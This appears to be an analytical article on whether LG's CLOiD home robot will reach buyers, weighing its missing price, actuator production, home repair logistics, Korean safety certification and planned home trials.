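Companies often show home robots at CES that they never sell. Samsung introduced Ballie, a rolling robot, in 2020 and later promised to start selling it in the summer of 2025, but still hadn't by January 2026. An enthusiastic reception for CLOiD on 5 January would therefore be weak evidence that anyone will be able to buy one.

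A price would be a much better sign, because LG would have to know what the robot costs to make before setting one. LG gave neither a price nor a release date in January 2026, as Fierce Sensors' *Meet LG CLOiD to fold your laundry and help prep breakfast* noted, and it has given none since. Renting out the robot for a monthly fee might suit LG better than selling it. LG already rents out appliances with maintenance included in South Korea, and customers could return a robot that disappointed them.

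**Production volume.** LG spent the second half of 2026 automating its pilot actuator line and improving quality, according to *LG전자 김창태 CFO "AI 냉각 수주 3조 돌파…로봇부품 선점* (박, 2026). LG has given no production target for complete robots. If each robot had 14 arm joints and 12 leg joints, 10,000 robots would need 260,000 actuators, not counting hands, neck and waist. That is less than 1% of the motors LG makes in a year. Motor supply is therefore unlikely to limit production, but LG would still have to assemble, calibrate and test each robot.

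Suppose 10,000 households use their robots for two hours a day and each robot breaks down once every 500 hours of use. Each robot would need a repair every 250 days, so the fleet would need 40 repairs a day. LG already sends technicians to people's homes to fix washing machines, an advantage that 1X and Unitree lack. The technicians would need new training, spare robot hands and batteries, and a way to move a 60 kg robot that can't stand up.

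LG would also need to show that the robot is safe. In November it agreed with the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement to seek pilot safety certification for CLOiD and other robots, as 황 reported. The institute is still developing its evaluation system for humanoids, with LG's help, so a certificate is unlikely to be ready by the January event.

LG's 2030 target for homes leaves time for trials with families. The Korea Times reported in January 2026 that CLOiD would begin real-world testing in 2027. LG has since started testing in its Clarksville factory, but a home trial would show how the robot copes with conditions the factory lacks, such as stairs, pets and untrained owners. If LG announces a home trial in January, the useful details will be how many homes take part, how long the robots stay and whether LG's staff stay with them. A research robot could go on sale well before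 2030, and its delivery date would be the first that outside customers could hold LG to.
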